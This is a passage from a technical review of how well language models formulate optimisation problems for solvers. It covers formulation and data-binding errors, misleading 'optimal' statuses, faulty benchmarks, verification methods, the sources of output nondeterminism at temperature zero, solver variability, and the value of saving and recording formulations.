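| Omitted constraint | No plywood limit | "Optimal": 6 cabinets, profit 24 |
| Misread constraint | "At most 6 sheets" becomes "exactly 6 sheets" | "Optimal": 2 desks and 2 cabinets, profit 18 |
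| Wrong variable type | Fractions of a cabinet allowed | "Optimal": 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, profit 21 |
| Wrong data in the right constraint | Labour hours of desks and cabinets swapped | "Optimal": 6 desks, profit 30 |
| Code that does not run | A misspelled function name | An error message |
| Correct but slow formulation | A needlessly large constant in a constraint | The right plan, but late or not at all |

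An omitted constraint tends to make the answer look too good, but a verifier that includes the missing constraint, here the plywood limit, will reject it. A constraint that is too strict can rule out better plans, and this error is harder to catch. Two desks and two cabinets are a feasible plan, so a verifier that tests only the constraints will pass it, although the workshop loses $200 a week.

*OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example of a formulation that is too strict. The task is to ship medicine as cheaply as possible from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. A model reasoned that sending medicine from one surplus region to another could only add cost, so it allowed direct shipments only. But a detour can be cheaper, for example when the direct route costs 10 per unit and the two legs of the detour cost 3 and 4.

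*SemOPT* (2026) divides errors by whether running the code exposes them. It counts a program as visibly wrong if it crashes or if the solver finds the problem infeasible. Infeasibility indicates an error only if the real problem is known to have a solution.

### "Optimal" status on a wrong formulation

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, measured how often the status misleads. They gave 11 general-purpose models 561 tasks, each with a description of the problem and its data fields. The models wrote programs for Gurobi, and the researchers compared the resulting objective values with verified ones. Of the 6,171 programs, 69.1% gave the right value. The table shows five of the models:

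| Model | Status "optimal" | Right value | Wrong despite "optimal" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 522 | 512 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 478 | 442 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 470 | 447 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 466 | 441 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 369 | 313 | 15.2 |
| All 11 models | 4,602 | 4,264 | 7.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 478 programs that ran and reached a proven optimum, of which 442 gave the right value and 36 the wrong one. Someone who relied on the "optimal" status alone would accept a wrong answer about one time in 13. Ranking the models by status is also misleading, because Opus has more "optimal" results than GPT-5.5 but fewer right ones. Five smaller models trained specially for optimisation did much worse, with 36% of their "optimal" results wrong.

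If Gurobi ran with its default settings, a few of the mismatches may come from correct formulations. By default, Gurobi stops once the optimality gap is below 0.01%, while the check allowed a difference of only 0.0001%.

Wrong "optimal" results were most common in two groups of tasks, which made up 9% of the benchmark but 32% of these errors. One group involves products of variables. Suppose a company pays a communication cost if it puts one department in Leeds and another in York. With yes-or-no variables a and b for the two choices, the cost depends on their product, z = ab. A linear formulation replaces the product with three constraints:

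```
z ≤ a
z ≤ b
z ≥ a + b − 1
```

If the model omits the last line, a solver that minimises cost can always set z to 0, so communication adds nothing to the cost. The program still runs and reports an optimum, but the reported cost is too low.

Most failures on these tasks were visible, however. In 82% of them, the user would get no "optimal" status, for example because the code crashed or the solver stopped early. The survey by Peran and colleagues cites an estimate that pure coding errors cause only 21 to 31% of failures. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, since a formulation error can also make a problem infeasible or too slow to solve. The survey also cites an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.2's code gave a feasible solution for 91.1% of a set of composite problems, but only 0.5% of its formulations were correct.

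### What the models misread

In May 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, examined wrong formulations directly. They gave three models 100 types of problem and tested the resulting programs on 4,577 instances. They then looked at the twelve problems on which OR-Tools programs most often returned solutions that broke the real constraints. In every case, the model had mistranslated the text:

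| Cause | Share of the audited failures (%) |
|---|---|
| One or two constraints dropped from a long description | 38 |
| Output variables that did not match the verifier's format | 36 |
| A familiar problem recognised and the actual text overlooked | 16 |
| Special values misread, such as a zero taken to mean "no connection" | 10 |

The second cause may exaggerate the models' errors, because Wang and colleagues attribute it to an ambiguous output format. The third is a different kind of misreading. In the travelling purchaser problem, for example, a buyer has to visit only enough markets to obtain every product, but a model wrote constraints for a tour that visits every market.

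The programming language also affects how many errors go undetected. With OR-Tools, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 70.2% of the instances, and 89.3% of the solutions it returned were correct. With MiniZinc, a modelling language that checks a formulation for consistency before solving it, the model solved only 52.2%, but 92.4% of the solutions it returned were correct. When it wrote its own search program in Python, 81.2% of the returned solutions were correct.

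The OPT-Engine experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that models rely partly on memorised formulations. More technical wording hardly changed DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy, while one or two simple extra constraints clearly lowered it, even with a solver. Accuracy also fell in an inventory problem when the researchers limited the order on one day and required a minimum stock on another. They repeated the experiments with GPT-5.1 and concluded that writing the constraints is the main bottleneck.

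Chen and colleagues also changed the objective, for example by adding a fixed detour of 10 kilometres to every tour, and accuracy hardly changed. This is a weaker test, because adding a constant doesn't affect which plan is best. An objective that favours different plans might be harder to formulate.

### Wrong numbers in the right constraint

A model can choose the right variables and constraints and still make mistakes when copying the data into its code. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls this copying step "binding". In one of the paper's problems, a batch of catalyst earns 7.12 and takes 1.85 hours in a reactor and 5.99 hours on a packaging line. The model has to put each of these values, and nearly a dozen more like them, in the right place in the code.

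To separate binding from the rest of the formulation, the researchers kept the type of problem the same and increased the amount of data, from at most 10,000 tokens to between 23,000 and 35,000:

| Problem | GPT-5, small / large (%) | GPT-5 Nano, small / large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 100 / 90 | 100 / 32 |
| Transportation with two objectives | 70 / 48 | 60 / 0 |
| Queues and staffing | 80 / 66 | 56 / 0 |

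The transportation results are the clearest. Both models solved every small instance, so they could formulate the problem, and a larger instance needs the same formulation with more numbers. A model that copies each number with 99.9% accuracy has only a 37% chance of copying 1,000 numbers without a mistake. In Gao, Ge and colleagues' *OR-LLM-Bench*, GPT-5 Nano already failed abruptly on one task beyond about 2,000 tokens.

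Gao and colleagues also classify individual failures, counting one as a binding error if the program has the right number of variables and constraints but the wrong objective value. By that measure, 86% of Qwen2.5-32B's failures on resource-allocation problems were binding errors. This evidence is less certain because some of those failures may be structural errors, such as a reversed inequality, which would also leave the number of constraints unchanged.

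The remedy is to keep the data in a file and have the program read it. When the researchers supplied a correct file, accuracy on the affected types of problem rose by 12 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Companies often already have their data in a spreadsheet or database, so this is easy to do. When the numbers appear only in prose, a model has to extract them first. On resource allocation problems, accuracy was 58.1% with a model trained specifically for extraction, up from 51.2% with a model trained to do the whole task.

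### Correct but slow formulations

Two correct formulations of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve. One common cause is a needlessly large constant. Suppose x lies between 0 and 6, and x must be at most 2 if the yes-or-no variable z is 1. Li and colleagues compare two ways to write this:

```
loose:   x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z)
tight:   x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)
```

Both versions are correct when z is 0 or 1. But a solver starts by allowing fractional values of z, and at z = 0.5 the loose version permits x = 6 while the tight one permits at most 4. The loose version therefore gives weaker bounds, so the solver may have to examine many more cases.

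For each of their 561 tasks, Li and colleagues prepared an ordinary formulation and an expert one. The models' correct programs took about half to two thirds as long to solve as the ordinary formulations, but 1.5 to 2 times as long as the expert ones. These are averages of ratios, and the worst cases were far slower. In a task about relocating departments, GPT-5.5 used 5,472 yes-or-no variables where the expert used 288, and Gurobi took 178 times as long to solve it. Qwen 3.6 27B's slowest correct program ran for almost two hours on a problem that the expert formulation solved in 15 seconds.

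The typical correct program took about half a minute to solve, and in 56% of cases the model took longer to write the code than the computer took to run it. But the slowest tenth of the programs accounted for around 70% of the total solving time. A formulation's size is a poor guide to its speed, since 61% of the 735 correct programs that were smaller than the expert's were slower. The tasks may overstate the gap between the model and experts, because the researchers built each one around a technique that an expert could exploit.

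Asking the model for a faster program can lower accuracy and typically does little for speed. Wang and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that also suggested ways to speed up the search. With OR-Tools, the added suggestions lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 43.9% to 36.5%, while GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained less than one point. The median speed-up was close to zero for all three models.

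Models sometimes add bounds without proving that they are valid. In the workshop, the best fractional plan has three desks, so a model might add x ≤ 3 to narrow the search. The solver would then return three desks and one cabinet, with a profit of 19, as the optimum, although the true optimum has four desks. On the 19 problems where DeepSeek-V3.2 added bounds of this kind, its accuracy fell by an average of 6.7 points. GPT-5.3-Codex, whose bounds were usually valid, gained 2.8 points on 11 such problems.

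### Faults in the benchmarks

Most of these results rest on a comparison of objective values, which a wrong formulation can match by luck. In the workshop, it depends on the profit per cabinet:

| Profit per cabinet | Correct formulation | Without the plywood limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 desks, profit 20 | 4 desks, profit 20 |
| 4 | 4 desks, profit 20 | 6 cabinets, profit 24 |
| 6 | 2 desks and 2 cabinets, profit 22 | 6 cabinets, profit 36 |

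A benchmark that uses a profit of 3 would count the wrong formulation as correct. The workshop's plan would also be fine until the price of cabinets went up. *OptArgus* (2026) lists other errors that can go unnoticed when the values match, such as "exactly two" becoming "at most two".

Lucky matches seem rare in practice. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports a manual review of 359 DeepSeek V4 Flash results with the right value, and only four had a faulty formulation. In one of the four, the model had changed some links in a network, but the best path did not use them. Zhang and colleagues found no errors in the 30 matching results they checked from their own model, although a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 10%. Gao and colleagues argue that their randomly generated decimals make a coincidence extremely unlikely. They also excluded infeasible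 problems, because a broken formulation can easily be infeasible too.

Comparing the formulations themselves would avoid the problem, but two correct formulations can look quite different. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) describes methods that turn each formulation into a graph and test whether the graphs match. These tests can reject a correct formulation that uses different variables.

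Wrong reference answers are a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues had experts in operations research review three common test sets four times over a month. They found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in Mamo Complex and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The flawed problems variously had missing data, had wrong answers, or did not specify whether a quantity had to be a whole number. On the corrected sets, the same model's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%.

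Chen and colleagues tested solver code on the same three benchmarks. Unless they used corrected versions, mistakes in the benchmarks may account for a good part of the large models' 35 to 65% error rates.

### Execution feedback and revisable formulations

The simplest repair method is to let the model run its program, read the output and try again. In October 2026, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, tested this on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. The model could run code up to ten times. In a second version, it first wrote down the sets, data, variables, objective and constraints, and could revise this formulation as it worked. The table shows average accuracy over the nine benchmarks:

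| Model | One attempt (%) | Execution feedback (%) | Feedback and revisable formulation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.6 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.5 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.5 | 72.5 | 72.3 |

Better formulations probably explain little of Qwen3-14B's 49-point gain. With one attempt, it scored far below the smaller Qwen3-8B, so many of its first programs may have failed for technical reasons. The gains of 6 to 7 points for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.6-27B better show how much feedback helps a model whose code usually runs. The written formulation helped some models a lot and others not at all. For Qwen3.5-9B, it increased token use by 84% and accuracy by 2.3 points.

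Feedback works best on errors that produce a message. It can also reveal a formulation error if the model checks the solution. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the program ran without errors, but the printed plan called for storing more goods than the warehouse could hold. The model detected this and reversed an inequality. But when the output looks plausible, it gives the model little evidence of whether the formulation is wrong, and Peran and colleagues warn that the model may replace a correct formulation with a wrong one.

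### Solver outcomes as a training signal

Solver results can also train a model to write better formulations. Zhang and colleagues let a 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B, write a program and revise it twice after seeing the solver's output. The reward was the average over the three versions:

```
reward = (c_1 + c_2 + c_3) / 3
```

Here c_t is 1 if version t runs and gives the right objective value, and 0 otherwise. A model that gets the first version right and then spoils it loses part of the reward. The researchers also trained a separate version on worked solutions and collected about 200 hints about common mistakes, such as swapping inflow and outflow in a network. The results on the corrected test sets were:

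| Version | IndustryOR (%) | Mamo Complex (%) | OptMATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.3 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Trained on worked solutions | 69.0 | 85.8 | 73.0 |
| Trained on solver outcomes | 72.0 | 85.4 | 75.7 |
| Solver outcomes, hints and five rounds | 78.5 | 92.3 | 91.0 |

The two kinds of training gave similar results, so the improvement did not come only from using the solver's outcomes. Both used data that the researchers had cleaned, and the cleaning seems to have mattered a great deal. Training on worked solutions from the original data lowered the average score from 68.2% to 57.9%, while training on the cleaned data raised it to 81.7%.

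Chen and colleagues also used solver outcomes as a reward when they trained Qwen3-4B. The method needs a correct objective value for every training problem, and it rewards incorrect formulations that happen to produce that value.

### Independent verifiers and tests on known cases

A verifier can catch a missing constraint if its author works from the problem description rather than the model's code. If the author reads the code first, the verifier may repeat the code's constraints, and then any solution from the solver will pass.

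Using the same language model to write the formulation and the verifier weakens the check. Suppose the model misreads a certain rule 5% of the time. If its two readings were independent, it would misread the rule both times only 0.25% of the time. But if something in the text causes the misreading, the model is likely to repeat it, and the joint rate could approach 5%. Starting a fresh conversation removes the influence of the earlier code, but not the model's general tendencies, such as assuming that every purchasing trip must visit all the markets.

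A different model or a person is more likely to notice the mistake, though an ambiguous sentence can mislead them too. When two readers disagree about a rule, the user should clarify it before trusting either version. Li and colleagues applied this principle to their benchmark by having one expert see only the problem description while another examined the reference formulations. The two compared notes only after submitting separate assessments.

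Changing the data is another way to find missing constraints. Peran and colleagues describe ReLoop, which changes the numbers in a constraint and checks whether the optimal value changes. It raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model. The change must be large enough to affect the optimal value of a correct formulation. In the workshop with the original profits, the best plan uses only four of the six sheets of plywood, so adding a seventh doesn't change the profit even if the formulation is correct. Cutting the supply to two sheets should lower the profit from 20 to 10. If the profit stays at 24, the plywood limit is missing.

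Users can also test a formulation on plans they already understand, by fixing the variables to each plan's values and running the solver. Six cabinets should be infeasible, and four desks should be feasible with a profit of 20. The second test catches the mistaken bound x ≤ 3, which a verifier of the final plan would miss. To test each rule, users need a plan that breaks only that rule, because a formulation missing one constraint will still reject a plan that breaks two.

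## Can the same answer be obtained twice?

Testing a formulation is useful only if the user keeps it, because a new one written by the language model may contain a different mistake. A model that answers directly may also return different numbers for the same prompt. Solvers vary too, but mainly in how long they take and which of several equally good plans they return.

### Four meanings of "the same answer"

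| What stays the same | Example | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Two replies match token for token | Debugging software that reads the replies |
| Decisions | Both replies recommend four desks and no cabinets | Carrying out the plan |
| Objective value | Both plans earn the same, perhaps with different products | Budgeting |
| Published finding | A second team measures about the same feasibility rate | Comparing models |

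Two replies can recommend the same plan in different words, or different plans that earn the same profit. A finding can also be repeatable when hardly any individual answer is. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions and cite experiments in which the final answers were often much more stable than the surrounding text.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

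A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The same prompt often gives different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token.

The reason is that computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  →  1000 + 4  →  1000     (1004 rounds to 1000)
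1000 + (4 + 4)  →  1000 + 8  →  1010     (1008 rounds to 1010)
```

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives a total of about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total both ways.

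*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the change in the order of addition between identical requests to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each processor core can add up whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a long sum among several cores and then combine the parts. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control.

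Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the changing order of additions to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives an identical result every time, even though thousands of operations run in parallel. The disagreement matters in practice because software can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size.

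Most rounding differences don't affect the text, but they can when two tokens are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Each later token depends on the text so far, so everything after such a switch can change. In the workshop problem, the two tokens might be "3" and "4" in the first plan the model tries. The model may still reach the same final plan, but through a different calculation in which it could make different errors.

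### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference affected only the wording.

All 1,000 texts were identical when the software always added numbers in the same order. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fixed-order software was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. People who use a model through a company's service can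 use such a mode only if the company offers it.

Yuan and colleagues, whose paper has since appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured the effect on test scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero in 12 settings, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points, on 30 competition problems from AIME and 500 problems from MATH500:

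| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points across 12 values means that the best and worst were at least 17 points apart, so a researcher who ran DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B once on AIME could have reported very different scores depending on the hardware. The two reasoning models varied more than the other two, probably because their outputs are much longer and more often reach a point where two tokens are almost equally likely.

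Accuracy was much steadier on the larger test, MATH500, which shows that a finding can be repeatable even when almost none of the texts are. In BF16, more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B's texts diverged between settings, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Either most of the diverging texts were still graded the same, or about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

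In FP32, only 2.2% of the texts diverged, but this format takes twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues also tried storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which needed 34% less memory than full FP32, and at most 3.4% of the texts diverged. All these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain for leading models and for optimisation problems.

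### Identical reruns on ConstraintBench

Tso and colleagues found no variation at all when they reran 20 randomly chosen ConstraintBench tasks at temperature zero. They conclude that this setting makes the benchmark deterministic. However, 20 matching pairs are weak evidence for that. If a share q of the tasks would give a different output on a second run, the chance of seeing no difference in 20 tasks is:

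```
(1 − q)^20
```

For q = 14%, this is still about 5%, so the test can't rule out that one task in seven would change. The check may also have compared only the final answers, which are short lists of decisions in a fixed format. The models could have reasoned differently and still reached the same plan. If the reruns took place soon after the originals, they would not reveal changes in the service over weeks or months.

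Getting the same answer every time also wouldn't show how reliable the model is. If a model gets a task right through a lucky choice between two nearly equally likely tokens, a deterministic system will repeat that choice every time, but the model may fail when the task is worded slightly differently. Joshi and colleagues make this argument against deterministic testing in general. In their experiments, models that seemed perfectly reliable on one version of a prompt often failed when the researchers paraphrased it and drew several samples. Fixed outputs help programmers find bugs, but measuring a success rate requires repeated samples.

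### Changes behind an unchanged name

Joshi and colleagues also warn that a provider can replace a model with a new version under the same name. OpenAI lets users set a seed for the random choices and returns a "system fingerprint" that helps them notice changes to its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. Using a dated version name is safer, as long as the provider still offers that version.

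A model can also become unavailable. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, was temporarily suspended, and became available again on 1 July. A company that needed the model to plan each day's deliveries would have had to switch to another one during the suspension. Open models avoid both problems because anyone can keep a copy of the weights.

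### Variation between generated formulations

Language models generate formulations token by token, as they do direct answers, so formulations vary too. *BBOWP-Bench* (Yamada, Hiroshima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems where nobody can write the objective as a formula, such as tuning the settings of a machine-learning program. The language model chooses which settings to search, over what ranges and with which algorithm. Its score is the share of 2,000 randomly generated set-ups that did no better than its own.

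For three tasks, each model wrote three formulations at temperature 1. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation for one of the tasks, with three descriptions of the same problem:

| Model | All settings listed | Partial clues | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 0.786 ± 0.046 | 0.614 ± 0.257 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.938 ± 0.107 | 0.718 ± 0.240 | 0.403 ± 0.055 |
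| GPT-5 mini | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.742 ± 0.177 | 0.480 ± 0.069 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.564 ± 0.287 | 0.497 ± 0.280 |

A full description leaves the model less to guess, which probably explains much of the pattern. Part of the pattern is a ceiling effect, since scores close to 1 have little room to vary. Three formulations are also too few for a precise standard deviation. The only constraints in these problems are the ranges of the variables.

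A single generation can still easily mislead. In the main experiment, which used one formulation per model, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.910 on the vaguest version of this task and GPT-5.2 scored 0.344. Averaged over three formulations, the scores were 0.614 and 0.497, so most of the difference disappeared. The error bars in the main experiment were only 0.018 and 0.032 because they came from running the search three times with the same formulation, which left out the larger variation between formulations.

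In *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models*, Talebi (2025) repeated a similar test ten times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models at temperature zero. The problems required some decisions before an uncertain quantity, such as demand, was known. The models wrote the objective about equally well each time, but their scores for the constraints and their coding errors varied widely. These models are old, so the size of the variation is weak evidence about current ones.

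Baek's results, also from August, are much steadier. Baek gave GPT-5.6 Sol a precise mathematical description of a type of problem, and the model wrote an algorithm for all instances of that type. Baek did this ten times for each of ten types, drawn from inventory control, queueing and the choice of products to offer. Three of the 100 algorithms were defective. Among the others, average costs differed by less than 1.3 percentage points for two of the inventory types, but by 6.8 points for a third, in which a warehouse supplies several stores. In one type of queueing network, all ten algorithms beat the best published method by 1.4% to 5.0%.

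A newer model and a precise description may both have contributed to this. Baek's prompts leave nothing to interpret, so the results don't show how much formulations written from everyday prose would vary.

### Solver variation

A solver can also behave differently from one run to the next on the same formulation. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes a sports-scheduling problem that IBM's solver CPLEX finished without branching on one computer, while the same version examined 1,426 cases on another type of computer.

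The usual cause is a tie between variables the solver could branch on. The solver scores these variables and picks the best, and if two have the same score, it typically takes the one listed first, so changing the order of the variables can send the search down a different path. Rounding can also create or break ties, which is why the type of computer matters. Many solvers also use random numbers to break ties, and according to Gurobi's support pages, changing the random seed alone can change the running time.

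Lodi and Tramontani report an experiment in which SCIP solved each of 67 problems 100 times, with the variables and constraints shuffled each time. Depending on the problem, the slowest run took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest. On 87 standard problems, running five other random seeds and keeping the fastest result reduced the average time by 31% for Gurobi and 41% for CPLEX, compared with the default seed.

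Such noise can be mistaken for improvement. In another experiment, Fischetti and Monaci took 38 problems that had been difficult for CPLEX and added a redundant constraint requiring a sum of nonnegative variables to be at least −1. They tested nine versions with different orderings, and eight were faster on average, by up to 25%. Because they had picked problems on which CPLEX had been slow, perhaps by bad luck, almost any change would have helped. The same bias could affect a study in which a language model is used to speed up slow formulations.

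If the solver runs until it has proved optimality, all this affects only the time and the choice among equally good plans, whose objective values are the same within the solver's tolerances. With a time limit, the objective value can change too. Suppose a problem takes between 20 and 100 seconds, depending on the seed, and the limit is 60. One run will prove its plan optimal, while another may stop with a worse plan. Even with a fixed seed, the result can vary because a busy computer gets less done in 60 seconds. Limiting the number of cases the solver examines, instead of the time, removes this dependence on the computer's speed.

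The number of threads also matters. Solvers use threads to examine several cases at once, so changing the number changes the order of the search, and in some solvers the order also depends on which thread finishes first. A new version of the solver can have a larger effect. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) estimates that better algorithms made solvers about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs over those two decades, and faster computers added another factor of 20. Newer solvers can solve many problems in seconds that older ones could not solve in a reasonable time. A finding that a solver cannot solve a problem within ten seconds therefore applies only to the version and computer tested.

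### Several optimal plans

Suppose the workshop earns 3 per desk and 2 per cabinet and can make fractions of each:

```
maximise    3x + 2y
subject to  6x + 4y ≤ 24    (labour)
             x + 2y ≤ 6     (plywood)
             x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0
```

The left side of the labour constraint is twice the profit, so no plan can earn more than 12. Every plan on the line from (3, 1.5) to (4, 0) earns that amount, including 3.5 desks and 0.75 cabinets. A solver can return any of these plans and correctly report it as optimal.

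The simplex method ends at one of the two corners. Lodi and Tramontani explain that the choice between them is essentially arbitrary and depends on rounding and the order of the variables. Inside a mixed-integer solver, that choice affects the rest of the search. In *Improving branch-and-cut performance by random sampling*, Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues use several of the optimal corners, which can make the solver faster and its running time more consistent.

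Two equally good rosters can assign different nurses to work on Christmas Day. The user can make the choice repeatable by adding a second objective. In the workshop example, the solver first finds the maximum profit of 12. It then fixes the profit at 12 and minimises the plywood, x + 2y, which leaves only (4, 0). For an update to an existing roster, a sensible second objective is to change as few shifts as possible.

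Multiple optima can also cause a benchmark to mark a correct answer wrong. If the benchmark compares plans instead of objective values and its reference answer is (3, 1.5), it would reject (4, 0), although both plans earn 12. This can't happen here if the workshop can make only whole units, because four desks is then the only plan that earns 12.

### Saving the formulation

Once a formulation is in a file, nobody has to call the language model again. A colleague can review it, and the solver can run it every week with new data. The model's randomness then enters once, when it writes the formulation, and not in every decision. The table shows three weeks in the workshop with the original profits of 5 and 4 and whole units only:

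| Labour (hours) | Plywood (sheets) | Correct saved formulation | Saved without the plywood limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 4 desks, profit 20 | 6 cabinets, which need 12 sheets |
| 20 | 6 | 2 desks and 2 cabinets, profit 18 | 5 cabinets, which need 10 sheets |
| 30 | 6 | 5 desks, profit 25 | 1 desk and 6 cabinets, which need 13 sheets |

Saving a formulation does not make it correct. Suppose the model writes a faulty formulation 5% of the time and every fault spoils the plan. If it writes a new formulation each week, the workshop can expect 2.6 bad plans a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. If the workshop instead keeps one formulation all year, there is a 5% chance that all 52 plans are bad, so the expected number is still 2.6.

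A saved formulation helps because it needs only one review. If a reviewer catches four faults in five, that review lowers the expected number of bad plans to about 0.5. If a new formulation were written each week, the same result would take 52 reviews. A fault in a saved formulation also has more chances to be noticed, and correcting it once fixes every later plan.

Baek tested something close to this by running saved algorithms on new instances without querying any model again. On new inventory problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms beat the best conventional method every time. Claude Fable 5's did so on all the problems with random delivery times, but on only 13 of the 30 with fixed ones. On those with fixed times, GPT-5.1's saved algorithm had costs 98% above the best conventional method's on average. Saving an algorithm makes it repeatable even if it is bad, but testing this one on a few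 new instances was enough to show that it performed poorly.

The advantage disappears if a chat assistant writes new code for every request, even when that code calls an exact solver. It also shrinks if a language model still extracts each week's data from emails, because a misread number can make the plan wrong. In that case, the user should save and check the extracted data as well.

A saved formulation can also become outdated. Suppose it limits a warehouse's shipments to 1,000 units because that is the warehouse's capacity. If the company expands the capacity to 1,500, the solver will keep applying the old limit and still report its plans as optimal. New rules, such as a legal limit on night shifts, also require someone to change the formulation and review it again.

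A direct answer can be saved too, but only as a record of one decision. If the data change, say from 24 hours of labour to 23, the model has to work out a new plan, which may break a constraint. Fixed-order software doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees the same text only for the same prompt.

### What to record

A study must report enough detail for others to repeat its measurements, and a company must be able to explain a particular plan months later, perhaps after the provider has withdrawn the model.

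| Part | Study | Deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Exact version, dates, provider, temperature, reasoning setting, output limit | The same, for the run that produced the formulation |
| Input and output | All prompts and all replies, including failures | The prompt, the problem description and the reply |
| Formulation | The code from every generation | The approved code, its reviewer and later changes |
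| Data | Problem instances and reference values | The exact data behind each plan |
| Solver | Version, seed, threads, tolerances, limits, computer | The same |
| Result | Feasibility and objective value for every run | Plan, status, bound and the verifier's report |

Baek sets a good example by publishing the code, the prompts and a record of every query, including the programs the model ran and the tokens it used. For open models, the record should also include the number format, batch size and processor type. Yuan and colleagues recommend running the model several times at a nonzero temperature and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. For a single run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32.

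Researchers should state what they repeated to calculate their error bars. Running a solver with five seeds shows only how much the solver varies. To measure how much the language model varies, researchers need to have it generate new formulations. Neither test shows how much the result depends on the choice of problems. Repeating each of ConstraintBench's 200 tasks ten times would give a better estimate for those tasks, but would leave uncertainty about how the model would do on others.

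A deployed system should store the plan itself, even if it also stores everything needed to compute it again. If the solver stopped at a time limit or the problem has several optimal plans, a second run may return a different plan from the one the company carried out.
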